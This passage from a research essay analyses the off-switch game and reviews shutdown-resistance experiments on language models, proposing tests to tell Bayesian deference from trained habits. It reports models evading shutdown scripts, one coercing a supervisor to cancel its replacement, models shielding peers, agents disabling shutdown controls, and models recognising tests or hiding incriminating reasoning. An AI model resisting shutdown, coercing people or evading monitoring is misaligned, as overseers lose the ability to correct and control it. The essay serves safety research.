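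A further objection is that an agent may not pursue everything that would help it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, staying on might help an agent with most of its goals, but the agent could still accept shutdown if it cared enough about doing what people ask.

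*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argues that this often doesn't help predict behaviour, because in many situations none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others. The paper suggests the idea should predict behaviour better where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Permanent shutdown is also easier to rank by power than most options, because an agent that is off can do nothing.

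Researchers also disagree about whether good behaviour in training will last. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes one way it might not. An agent with unwanted goals behaves well as long as it expects supervisors to penalise anything else. This earns it high rewards, which strengthen the goals behind the behaviour. Once it detects that training is over, it pursues those goals more openly.

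Thorstad (2026) argues that such failures become less likely as training gets broader. A simple agent that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests, but any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. He also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked if it would give every person a tumour to speed up the research, it refused.

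This is better evidence of what a model understands than of what it would do. The agent in the opposing scenario also understands what its supervisors want, and uses that knowledge to earn rewards. Answering a hypothetical question is quite different from accepting an interruption during a task.

### Obedience as a habit

An agent that is a poor optimiser may accept shutdown simply because training made stopping on request a habit. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a "stubborn" procedure that makes the same choice whatever its settings, so their theorem does not apply to it. If that choice is to stop when someone asks, the procedure accepts shutdown without any beliefs about what people want.

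An agent that stops out of habit can be safer than an exact reasoner. Carey's robot with the sign error updated exactly and still ignored the order to shut down, whereas a robot with the habit would have obeyed. Such a robot does not compare expected values, so the habit also protects against overconfidence like the file agent's. AssistanceZero worked equally well without its search, which suggests that even complex behaviour can persist without planning at the time of action.

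When waiting changes the average reward only slightly, the habit of waiting is hard to learn and can also be hard to lose. In an earlier version of the file example, the agent's exact σ was 0.5 and β was 0.25, and waiting lost about 0.02 hours on average. If rewards still vary with a standard deviation of 1, this loss equals one standard error only after about 2,500 occasions, or 2.5 million episodes at one occasion per thousand. But if each shutdown forfeits a reward of 1 for finishing the task, the loss equals one standard error after a single occasion. Developers who first teach a network to stop and then reward it only for finished tasks could therefore undo the habit quickly.

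A habit also depends on the cues that trigger it. A household robot that learned only to stop at the word "stop" may not recognise a shutdown order sent by another program. A Bayesian agent with a good model of its owner would treat both as evidence that she wants it to stop. If Thorstad is right that broader training makes such failures rarer, a network could also learn to treat them this way from training on many kinds of request.

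Turner and Tadepalli also expect better training to make agents easier to redirect towards outcomes that require staying on. In 2022, they wrote that reinforcement learning agents were not dangerous at the time because they could not learn the complex actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. An agent that accepts shutdown only because it can't find a way to avoid it may stop accepting it as its abilities improve. An agent with a firm habit of stopping might never look for a way to avoid shutdown, but the two would behave identically in any test where neither can avoid it.

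## What shutdown tests on language models have found

Researchers have tested whether language models accept shutdown, mostly by interrupting them in the middle of a task. How much a result bears on Theorem 1 depends on whether the model had reason to be unsure what the human wanted, whether the shutdown carried information about the value of the task, what the model would lose by stopping, and whether anyone measured its beliefs.

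### Palisade's maths test

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published a shutdown test that much of the later work responds to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the version by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and a command for fetching each new one. Partway through, the models received a warning that using the command again would start a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

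OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models tested, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was 67% when the message added that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the current task. It fell to 2% when the message added that the instruction took priority over any other.

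BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication, notes that Palisade also found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. With the instruction in the system prompt, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. The replication found about 15% in 100 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 22%.

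These rates provide little evidence about Theorem 1, because the test leaves out most of what gives the robot a reason to wait. As Thorstad points out, the models had no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt their task. It came after a few problems whether or not the work was going well, like the lightning strike in the hotel example. Solving maths problems was also very unlikely to harm the user. An exact reasoner that ruled out harm would have a Δ of zero, and since stopping meant abandoning the task, it would continue unless told to allow the shutdown.

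### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind re-examined Palisade's test. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each version of the instructions and used a stricter measure of compliance than Palisade's. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. If the model looked around first, they counted the run as a failure, even if it then asked for the next problem.

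- With no advance mention of a shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of runs.
- When the user's message told it to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%.
- When the message also made clear that this took precedence over every other instruction, and that it should keep asking for problems, it complied in all 1,000.

Gemini still complied every time when the researchers added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. With the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. BlueDot's replication also found no resistance from o4-mini in 100 runs with this wording. Finding no cases in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and finding none in 1,000 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

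Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models resisted shutdown because it was unclear which of two instructions took priority. When they kept the original instructions but moved the shutdown to after the task, all three models always complied. This counts against a strong drive to survive, but it is weak evidence of deference, because a shutdown after the task doesn't stop the model from completing it.

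Gemini may also have been confused about whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. Its written reasoning raised that question in a third of the runs where it had no advance warning and failed to comply. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers compares this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game may assume that the real puzzle is how to take it without ending the game.

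Critics in the same discussion are less reassured. One argues that the original warning was clear enough, since a person who agreed to hand over their pen during a maths quiz would not hide it. Another argues that the models had still worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, and that clearer instructions only outweighed this reasoning. The DeepMind researchers accept that models can reason this way about an assigned task, but doubt that the test reveals a survival goal that persists across tasks.

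Palisade gives a similar explanation in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, saying that reinforcement learning probably taught some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions. The remaining disagreement is about whether clearer wording removes the behaviour. In an update, Palisade told models that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction", and Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%. Landymore's *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a "Survival Drive"* reports 23% resistance from o3 and no meaningful resistance from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

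Thorstad gives a figure of 2% for Grok 4 under similar wording, which is hard to reconcile with the 97%. The position of the instruction may explain the difference, since Thorstad's figure is for an instruction in the user's message. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified wording in their version of the test, and it worked less well than their own wording.

An agent that reasons exactly about what the user wants could produce the DeepMind results. Suppose finishing the problems is worth 1 to the user if the task has priority, evading a shutdown is worth −3 if the shutdown has priority, and stopping is worth 0. If the agent gives probability q to the shutdown having priority, evading it is worth (1 − q) − 3q = 1 − 4q, so the agent should stop if q is above 25%. Wording that raises q from 20% to 99% would switch the agent from always evading to always stopping. But nobody measured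 q, and a network that just follows the most emphatic instruction would change in the same way.

### Resistance without an unfinished task

An experiment by Anthropic is harder to explain by conflicting instructions. In the version Thorstad describes, the company's Claude 4 model read fictional emails from which it could learn that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and it tried to coerce the supervisor into cancelling the shutdown. A commenter on the DeepMind post quotes Anthropic's finding that most models still resisted when they had no assigned goal, even though their replacement would have the same goals and perform better.

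If a model believed that description, the company would lose nothing from the shutdown, and the decision would be good evidence that replacement was the better option. Some models did not believe it, and in their written reasoning they doubted the replacement's goals or the executive's character. An agent that thinks a human is acting in bad faith has less reason to defer to them. Other models asserted that self-preservation mattered. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

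Models have also resisted the shutdown of other models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on a study by researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz, in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of another model in 99.7% of trials if the two had a history of positive interactions. The off-switch game has no direct counterpart to this, because it concerns the model's own action. Fortune also describes a Google DeepMind study in which sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared once the researchers removed prompt language that stressed the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, a researcher on the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language.

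### Interrupting coding agents

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on a much wider range of tasks. They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of coding agents at work and noted how each model responded. The recordings covered 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (problems in real software projects), 50 from Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 50 sessions from SWE-chat (developers' conversations with coding agents). They tested each model on every recording with six wordings of the request, each inserted at ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests.

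A model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the authorised operator. Continuing to work counted as non-compliance. Across all seven models, non-compliance averaged 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% on the SWE-chat sessions and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

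The rates were much higher in an earlier set of runs with no signature check, where the request arrived as plain text. Biyani and colleagues also hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during a task. Such a request doesn't come from the operator, so the right response is to ignore it. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one | Stopped by a hidden request |
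|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Theorem 1 assumes that the robot receives the human's answer without error, and the signature check makes that nearly true. Fable 5 always stopped when it could verify the request but often carried on when it could not, as an agent would if its decision depended on who sent the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely disobeyed a plain-text request, but it also stopped for most of the hidden ones, so its low rate of disobedience may partly reflect a tendency to obey any text that looks like an order.

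Qwen's behaviour fits the theory less well. On Terminal-Bench 2, 38.6% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, and few used the signature check. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that a request is genuine. Compared with carrying on, stopping is worth 10 if the request is genuine and −5 if it is forged. Stopping at once has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, while checking first and stopping only if the request is genuine has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2. By Good's theorem, an agent that trusted the check and its own updating would never expect to lose by checking.

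Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop. This happened in 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, although not all of them were resistance. In 18.5% of the classified non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop and mentioned no unfinished work but chose the option to postpone, which looks like a mistake in using the controls. In another 25.8%, the model explicitly put the task first.

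### Whether the reason for stopping matters

The six wordings allow a rough test of whether models respond to what a shutdown implies about the value of their work. In one, the agent learned that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes, which leaves little reason to finish. In another, it learned that it had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text) and was told to stop. Running low on tokens has nothing to do with whether the work is worthwhile.

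As the theory would predict, the cancellation produced the least non-compliance in all three collections, and the budget warning produced the most on SWE-bench Verified. Some models responded to the warning by hurrying. Without the signature check, the warning led to non-compliance in 20.6% of responses on SWE-bench Verified and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.

Other results fit less well. Without the check, the lowest rates came from a message that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, which gives no reason to think the task is worthless. The models may have taken the message as a sign that continuing would be harmful, or they may simply have learned to obey such phrases. The messages differ in authority and urgency as well as in what they imply about the task, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.

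Progress through the task also had an inconsistent effect. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, where more models objected that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench 2, it peaked at 4.5% near the middle and then fell to 1.9%. Stopping always meant leaving work unfinished, but nobody measured how much the models expected that work to be worth. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) instead describes a game with an explicit trade-off, in which the option worth the most points also brings a shutdown of a stated length.

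These tests also begin later than the off-switch game, in which the robot decides whether to let the human choose at all. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, the shutdown request has already arrived and the model decides whether to obey it. The researchers note that a model that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would count as fully compliant. An exact reasoner that prefers to wait for the human's decision also obeys a refusal, but a trained network could learn one behavior without the other.

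### Why a rate alone settles little

On the Bayesian account, a model accepts shutdown because it is unsure what people want and treats their decision to shut it down as evidence of what they want. A low rate of resistance is consistent with this account, but also with developers having trained the model to follow a rule against resisting. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published rules already require its models never to resist shutdown, and that Microsoft AI proposed a similar constraint for its own models in September 2026. If inference about people's wishes and a trained rule would each make a model stop 99% of the time, seeing it stop is no reason to favour either explanation.

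A high rate does not refute the account either. An exact reasoner may carry on if the shutdown is uninformative, if it doubts the source of the request, or if it is confident that its work is useful. The theorem fails to describe a system only if the system's beliefs and situation meet the theorem's conditions and it still doesn't wait. None of these studies measured the probabilities the models assigned to harm, to the request being genuine, or to the human making a mistake. Biyani and colleagues classified the reasons models stated, but 52.1% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench Verified gave none, and a stated reason may not be the real one.

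An ideal reasoner that faced the same choice 1,000 times with the same beliefs would choose the same way each time unless it was indifferent. The 23.4% rate for o4-mini therefore suggests some randomness in its beliefs or its choices, but the rate alone doesn't distinguish between the two. The household robot that estimated a probability from three random draws ignored its owner one time in eight, and a robot with an unreliable habit of stopping could do so equally often.

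The rate also depends on what counts as resistance. Biyani and colleagues recorded 502 non-compliant responses in the 4,200 runs without a signature check, or about 12%. In 385 of them, the model only kept working. The scoring rule in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts arguing against a shutdown or asking to postpone it, but not doing the task. Under that rule, the rate would be below 3%.

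Another limitation of tests that only ask for a preference is that a model's answer may differ from what it does when someone interrupts its work. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between "KEEP" and "STOP" in made-up shutdown scenarios. The paper cautions that choosing "KEEP" does not demonstrate a self-preservation motive. It also cites a 2023 questionnaire study in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback.

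### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always complies in those, but resists 20% of the time otherwise. It would resist in 2% of tests, but 20% of the time in ordinary use. Recognition can also raise the measured rate of resistance, as may have happened when Gemini took the shutdown notice for part of a puzzle. In both cases, the model is responding to what the testers seem to want, so it may behave differently in a real shutdown.

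Biyani and colleagues used two other language models as judges to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use averaged 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked no more artificial to the judges than ordinary work. However, the shutdown exchange had raised the SWE-chat average from 0.43 to 0.79, and the models under test may respond to different clues than the judges do.

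Researchers may not be able to tell whether a model has noticed a test by asking it or reading its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this model can often tell evaluations from real use even when it doesn't mention the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour, a category much broader than shutdown resistance. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable, partly because models can recognise evaluations. It also found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it, so that reasoning is a less dependable guide to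 whether the model knew it was being tested.

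## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

The same rate of compliance can have several causes, each of which would make the rate respond differently to a new situation. An experimenter can therefore vary one condition at a time and see which explanation fits the results. A convenient subject is the file agent from the earlier examples, for which U is the number of hours a change would save the user.

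### Five explanations and what they predict

Five explanations of the agent's behaviour are worth testing against each other:

- It updates almost exactly and picks the best option by its beliefs.
- It updates, but its belief about U is narrower than the evidence warrants.
- It updates exactly within a misspecified model. In the version tested here, it treats the user's decisions as random interruptions.
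- It follows instructions, whatever it knows about U. It waits if they tell it to and acts if they don't.
- Training gave it a drive to finish tasks, so it avoids anything that might stop it.

| What the experimenter changes | Near-exact updating | Overconfident updating | Misspecified model | Instruction-following | Drive to finish tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More uncertainty about the user's wishes | Waits more | Waits more, but needs a larger increase | Still acts | Does as told | Still acts |
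| More errors by the user | Stops waiting at the error rate that theory gives | Stops waiting at a lower error rate | Still acts | Does as told | Still acts |
| Random shutdown | Stops waiting | Stops waiting | Still acts | Does as told | Still acts |
| More inference effort | Little change | Waits more, if too little computation caused the error | Still acts | Does as told | Still acts, and may find more ways around a shutdown |
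| The user's information by another route | Stops waiting and drops harmful changes | Stops waiting and drops harmful changes | Still doesn't wait, but drops harmful changes | Does as told | Carries on even with harmful changes |

The random-shutdown test is easiest to interpret if the random shutdowns are as frequent as the user's. Suppose the agent's belief about U is a bell curve with a mean of 0.75 hours and a standard deviation of 1. A user who makes no errors refuses 23% of such changes, and waiting for her gains an average of 0.13 hours compared with acting. The experimenter then replaces her with a timer that blocks a random 23% of changes, and tells the agent so. Waiting now loses an average of 0.17 hours because the timer, like the lightning strike in the hotel example, blocks good changes as often as bad ones. If the agent still waits as often as it did for the user, it isn't waiting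 for information.

The experimenter could give the agent the user's information in advance, in a note where the user has written what the change is worth to her. An exact agent then has nothing to learn by asking. If the note shows that the change would waste her time, the exact agent and the agent with the misspecified model both drop it, while the agent with a drive to finish carries on. The note should contain everything the user knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves that a limited channel between human and agent can make even an optimal agent defer less, so if the agent waited more or less often after a partial note, the result would be hard to interpret.

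Inference effort, the amount of computation a model uses before it answers, is the hardest condition to interpret. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, had language models predict a human decision, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then either act on the prediction or escalate to a human. Extended reasoning made Qwen3.5-9B's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less. It made the better choice 62% of the time with extended reasoning alone, 64% when told only that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, and 79% with both. GPT-5-mini made the better choice 65% of the time at the start, 73% with more reasoning, 76% with the stated cost and 87% with both. Extra effort can therefore change a model's accuracy, its confidence and its use of the costs at the same time. To separate these effects, an experimenter would need to state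 the costs in every condition and measure the model's confidence separately.

Changing only the instructions tests the fourth explanation directly. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built office and software tasks this way. Each task has an official route and a shortcut, such as disabling the shutdown controls on a machine to keep a training run going. The baseline version forbids the shortcut. Other versions make the rule vague, raise the stakes, tell the agent that someone is watching, or permit the shortcut. One version permits the shortcut but makes it useless, which shows whether agents take it out of habit. Another forbids the shortcut and blocks the official route.

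Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. Plain instruction-following can't explain the rise, because the shortcut was forbidden whether or not the official route was blocked. A drive to finish tasks could explain it, but so could an attempt to infer what the user wants, if the model guesses that she would prefer the shortcut to nothing. To tell these two explanations apart, an experiment would have to block the official route and also vary the evidence about what the user wants.

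### A worked design

Varying the user's error rate gives the sharpest numerical test. According to the threshold Agrawal and colleagues derived, an agent whose belief is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² should wait if |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). Suppose the evidence supports a mean of 0.75 hours and a variance of 1, and the experimenter tests users whose β is 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent with the exact posterior waits for the first two users and acts without asking the third. An overconfident agent that has the right mean but believes the variance is 0.25 acts without asking any of them.

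| User's β | Largest mean at which the exact agent waits | Exact agent's Δ (hours) | Largest mean at which the overconfident agent waits | Overconfident agent's Δ (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.103 | 0.5 | −0.019 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.25 | −0.092 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.072 | 0.125 | −0.195 |

A real system would probably not switch so sharply. Suppose each agent chooses with some randomness, so that the odds of waiting are e^(Δ/0.05) to 1. The exact agent then waits in 89%, 70% and 19% of trials, and the overconfident one in 41%, 14% and 2%. The overconfident agent waits fairly often for the most reliable user because it is nearly indifferent between waiting and not waiting. The two agents differ most at β = 0.5, so a researcher who can run only one condition should use that one.

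The design also needs a condition in which the exact agent acts. At the two lower levels of β it waits, as an agent instructed to wait would, and only the third user separates them. Similarly, the experimenter needs to add a case where the overconfident agent should wait, because otherwise it behaves like an agent with a drive to finish. Raising σ² to 8 would provide that case if the overconfident agent still believed σ² was a quarter of its true value. With β at 0.25, its threshold would be 4 and it would wait, while the agent with the drive would still act.

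Wängberg and colleagues say that bell-curve beliefs and this form of human error are typically unrealistic. This matters less in an experiment where the researcher can generate the data and the user's decisions to fit both assumptions. In a test with real people, the researcher would have to derive the thresholds from the measured reliability of their answers.

### When overconfidence looks like distrust

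The worked design cannot show which belief is wrong. The threshold depends on σ² and β only through their ratio, so dividing σ² by four has the same effect as multiplying β by four. Suppose an agent is right about σ² but thinks every user's β is four times its true value. It takes the three users' β to be 1, 2 and 4, which gives thresholds of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The overconfident agent has the same thresholds, so both agents act in all three cases.

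Adding more conditions of the same kind can't separate overconfidence from distrust, because an agent that believes the variance is a quarter of its true value and one that believes β is four times its true value will make the same choice whatever mean, variance and error rate the experimenter sets. Statisticians call this an identification problem. It matters in practice because an agent that is overconfident about the goal needs better-calibrated beliefs about what the user wants, while one that distrusts the user needs better evidence of how reliable she is.

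One experiment that could separate the two explanations pairs the agent with a user who makes no errors and measures the highest waiting cost the agent accepts. For this user β is zero, so the distrustful agent, which multiplies β by four, behaves like the exact agent. In the original file example, where the mean was 1 hour, the distrustful and exact agents should accept any cost up to about 0.083 hours, and the overconfident agent only up to about 0.004. At the lower mean in the worked design, the limits are 0.131 hours for the distrustful and exact agents and 0.015 hours for the overconfident one.

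*Beyond Mimicry* suggests a way to find this limit. In its points game, it varied the length of the shutdown, or the size of another penalty, over eleven levels with 50 runs at each. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices to estimate the switching point, the level at which a model would take the points half the time. An experimenter could vary how much the model loses by waiting in the same way. But the method assumes that a switching point exists. Of the 48 combinations of model and outcome in that study, 26 showed no detectable trade-off, and only 15 had a switching point within the range tested. A model without a switching point has no such limit to measure, and its absence would count against both kinds of updating.

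The agent must also believe that the user makes no errors. If its σ is correct but it still thinks her β is just under 0.5, it too will give up only about 0.004 hours. The experimenter could reduce this risk by showing the agent a long record of faultless decisions, or by letting a program that knows U decide for her. Measuring the agent's beliefs separately would still be safer.

Two questions would be enough to tell the explanations apart in the worked design. The first is how likely the change is to waste the user's time. The exact and distrustful agents should answer 23%, and the overconfident one 7%. The second is how likely the most reliable user is to approve a change that would lose her an hour. The exact and overconfident agents should answer about 2%, and the distrustful one 27%.

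The probabilities the agent states may not be the ones that guide its choices. To check this, the experimenter can calculate which option is best according to the agent's answers and compare it with the option the agent chooses. If the two match but the choice is wrong, the fault is in the agent's beliefs. If they differ, either the answers don't reflect the agent's beliefs or the agent doesn't act on them.

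### How many trials

The number of trials depends on how small a difference the experiment has to detect. Suppose a system waits in 80% of trials in one condition and 60% in another. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

The experiment therefore needs about 80 trials per condition. To tell 80% from 70%, it needs about 290, because halving the difference almost quadruples the number. To tell the exact agent from the overconfident one at β = 0.5, where their waiting rates are 70% and 14%, it would need only about ten trials for each agent.

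Several published experiments had sample sizes near or below these numbers. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used 250 scenarios per condition, but only 50 in the runs with extended reasoning. A sample of 50 would detect a difference between 80% and 60% about three times in five. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran each model 21 times in each version, which is enough for comparisons across all ten models but not for detecting small effects in any one of them. Pooling the models is also risky, because two of the ten accounted for two thirds of the shortcuts.

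These figures assume independent trials. Repeated runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results, so they add less information than new scenarios. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.1 between results within a scenario, the experiment needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many trials, or about 150 per condition.

### Existing versions of the game

The best-known off-switch experiment, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), predates modern language models. It rewards a simulated robot for reaching a goal on a small grid. The direct path crosses a square that has a 50% chance of freezing the robot until the episode ends. The robot can disable this interruption by taking a detour to press a button.

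In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct path takes 8 steps and scores 42 if nothing interrupts the robot, while the detour takes 12 steps and scores 38. A frozen robot loses a point per step until step 100. With a 50% chance of interruption, the direct path scores 0.5 × 42 − 0.5 × 100 = −29 on average, well below the detour's 38, so an agent that maximises reward presses the button. Like the timer in the random-shutdown test, the interruption gives no information about anything the robot's reward depends on, so Theorem 1 gives no reason to leave the switch alone.

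Leike and colleagues trained small networks, with two layers of 100 units each, using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. The A2C networks learned to press the button, while the Rainbow networks ignored it. A2C estimates how well its own behaviour works out, including interruptions. Rainbow estimates how good each action would be if the best actions followed, so interruptions need not lower its estimate for the direct path. Rainbow ignored the button only after a small change to the program made it learn from the action the robot was forced to take instead of the one it had chosen. Both kinds of network had the same reward and the same switch, and neither was built to represent a person's wishes. The difference came from the learning rule, a possible cause that none of the five explanations covers.

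Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models the same grid as text, without describing the goal or the reward. They cut episodes to 50 steps and scored safety by the reward in uninterrupted episodes. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, close to the maximum, and GPT-4.1-mini scored −46. By those scores, the first model accepts interruption and the second does not.

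In the records of the runs, the Qwen model mistook the letter marking the interruption square for an object to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it had picked the object up. GPT-4.1-mini's score is close to the −50 that a robot scores if it never reaches the goal, so the model was probably lost rather than resisting shutdown. Neither score is evidence about how a model treats an off switch that it recognises.

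*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* tests approximate beliefs more directly. It simulates 1,000 games in which a robot learns a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons and then chooses whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. The robot forms its beliefs in four ways. The first uses only the most probable set of tastes, with no uncertainty, which the paper treats as equivalent to an ordinary neural network. Two others approximate the posterior with a bell curve, one using the Laplace approximation and the other using expectation propagation, which is more accurate. The last samples from the skewed posterior itself.

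The robot with the single estimate never deferred, as the theory predicts for a robot that is certain and faces a fallible human. The other three methods produced similar proportions of each choice, and the sampling method came closest to the best decisions. The paper concludes that approximating the posterior is much better than ignoring uncertainty. This supports the view that moderate errors are often harmless, at least for one taste and 30 comparisons. But the paper reports totals over all the games, and two methods with equal totals could still disagree in many of them. The robot also calculated its best option by formula, so the simulation covers errors in belief but not errors that training might introduce into the choice.

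For language models, the act-or-escalate task is the closest match to the game. Escalating carries a fixed penalty and the human's answer counts as correct, so escalating resembles waiting for an error-free user. If the penalty for a wrong answer is R times the penalty for escalating, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R, which is 75% when R is 4.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured confidence and caution separately, as the identification problem requires. They first told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and found the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models that tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was high. They then withheld the accuracy and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. For example, if a model escalated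 as often as it had when told the accuracy was 85%, it would count as 85% confident.

By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 cases, or 66%. A model's confidence hardly predicted its threshold. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its accuracy at 97%, well above the true figure, yet it was one of the two models with a threshold over 100%. Someone who saw only how often it escalated might have called it underconfident.

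The task still leaves out much of the off-switch game. The models had no switch to disable, the human never erred, and escalating handed over a prediction instead of permission to act. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* instead interprets existing shutdown tests as assistance games, with the language model as the robot. But those tests don't set the model's uncertainty or the human's error rate, so they can't be used to locate a threshold.

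### A first experiment with a small network

A sensible first step would be to train a small network on a simulated file task in which a computer can calculate the exact answer. In each episode, the simulator draws U from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. The network receives one or more readings of U, each with an error variance of 2, along with the user's β and the penalty for waiting. It then acts, waits or switches itself off.

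After k readings, the exact posterior has a variance of 2/(k + 1) and a mean of k/(k + 1) times the average reading. A single reading of 1.5 gives a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 1, as in the worked design. Seven readings averaging about 0.86 give the same mean but a variance of 0.25. With β at 0.5, an exact agent therefore waits after the one reading but acts after the seven. A network that acts in both cases may be treating one reading as if it were seven.

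The network should have two outputs, a probability distribution over U and a choice, so that the researcher can check each against the exact answer. Because U is known in the simulation, the researcher can score all three choices in every episode, which removes most of the noise that made waiting slow to learn by trial and error. The researcher could train a second copy only on the results of its own choices, to see how much of any failure comes from that noise. The researcher should also leave some situations out of training, such as users with β above 0.5, to test whether the network has learned a rule that carries over to new cases.

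Before applying the tests to a system whose workings are unknown, researchers should try them on networks with known faults. They could train one network for each explanation:

- The near-exact network learns from the exact posterior.
- The overconfident one learns from a mean-field approximation, which in the earlier example with letters and photos cut the variance to a quarter.
- The misspecified one trains with a user whose decisions are random.
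- The instruction-follower earns its reward for obeying an input that tells it to wait or to act.
- The last network receives a bonus for every finished reorganisation, whatever U is.

A colleague who doesn't know which network is which would then run the tests and try to name the fault in each. If the tests can't tell apart five networks whose faults are known, they are unlikely to work on a language model.

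### What a test of a large model would need

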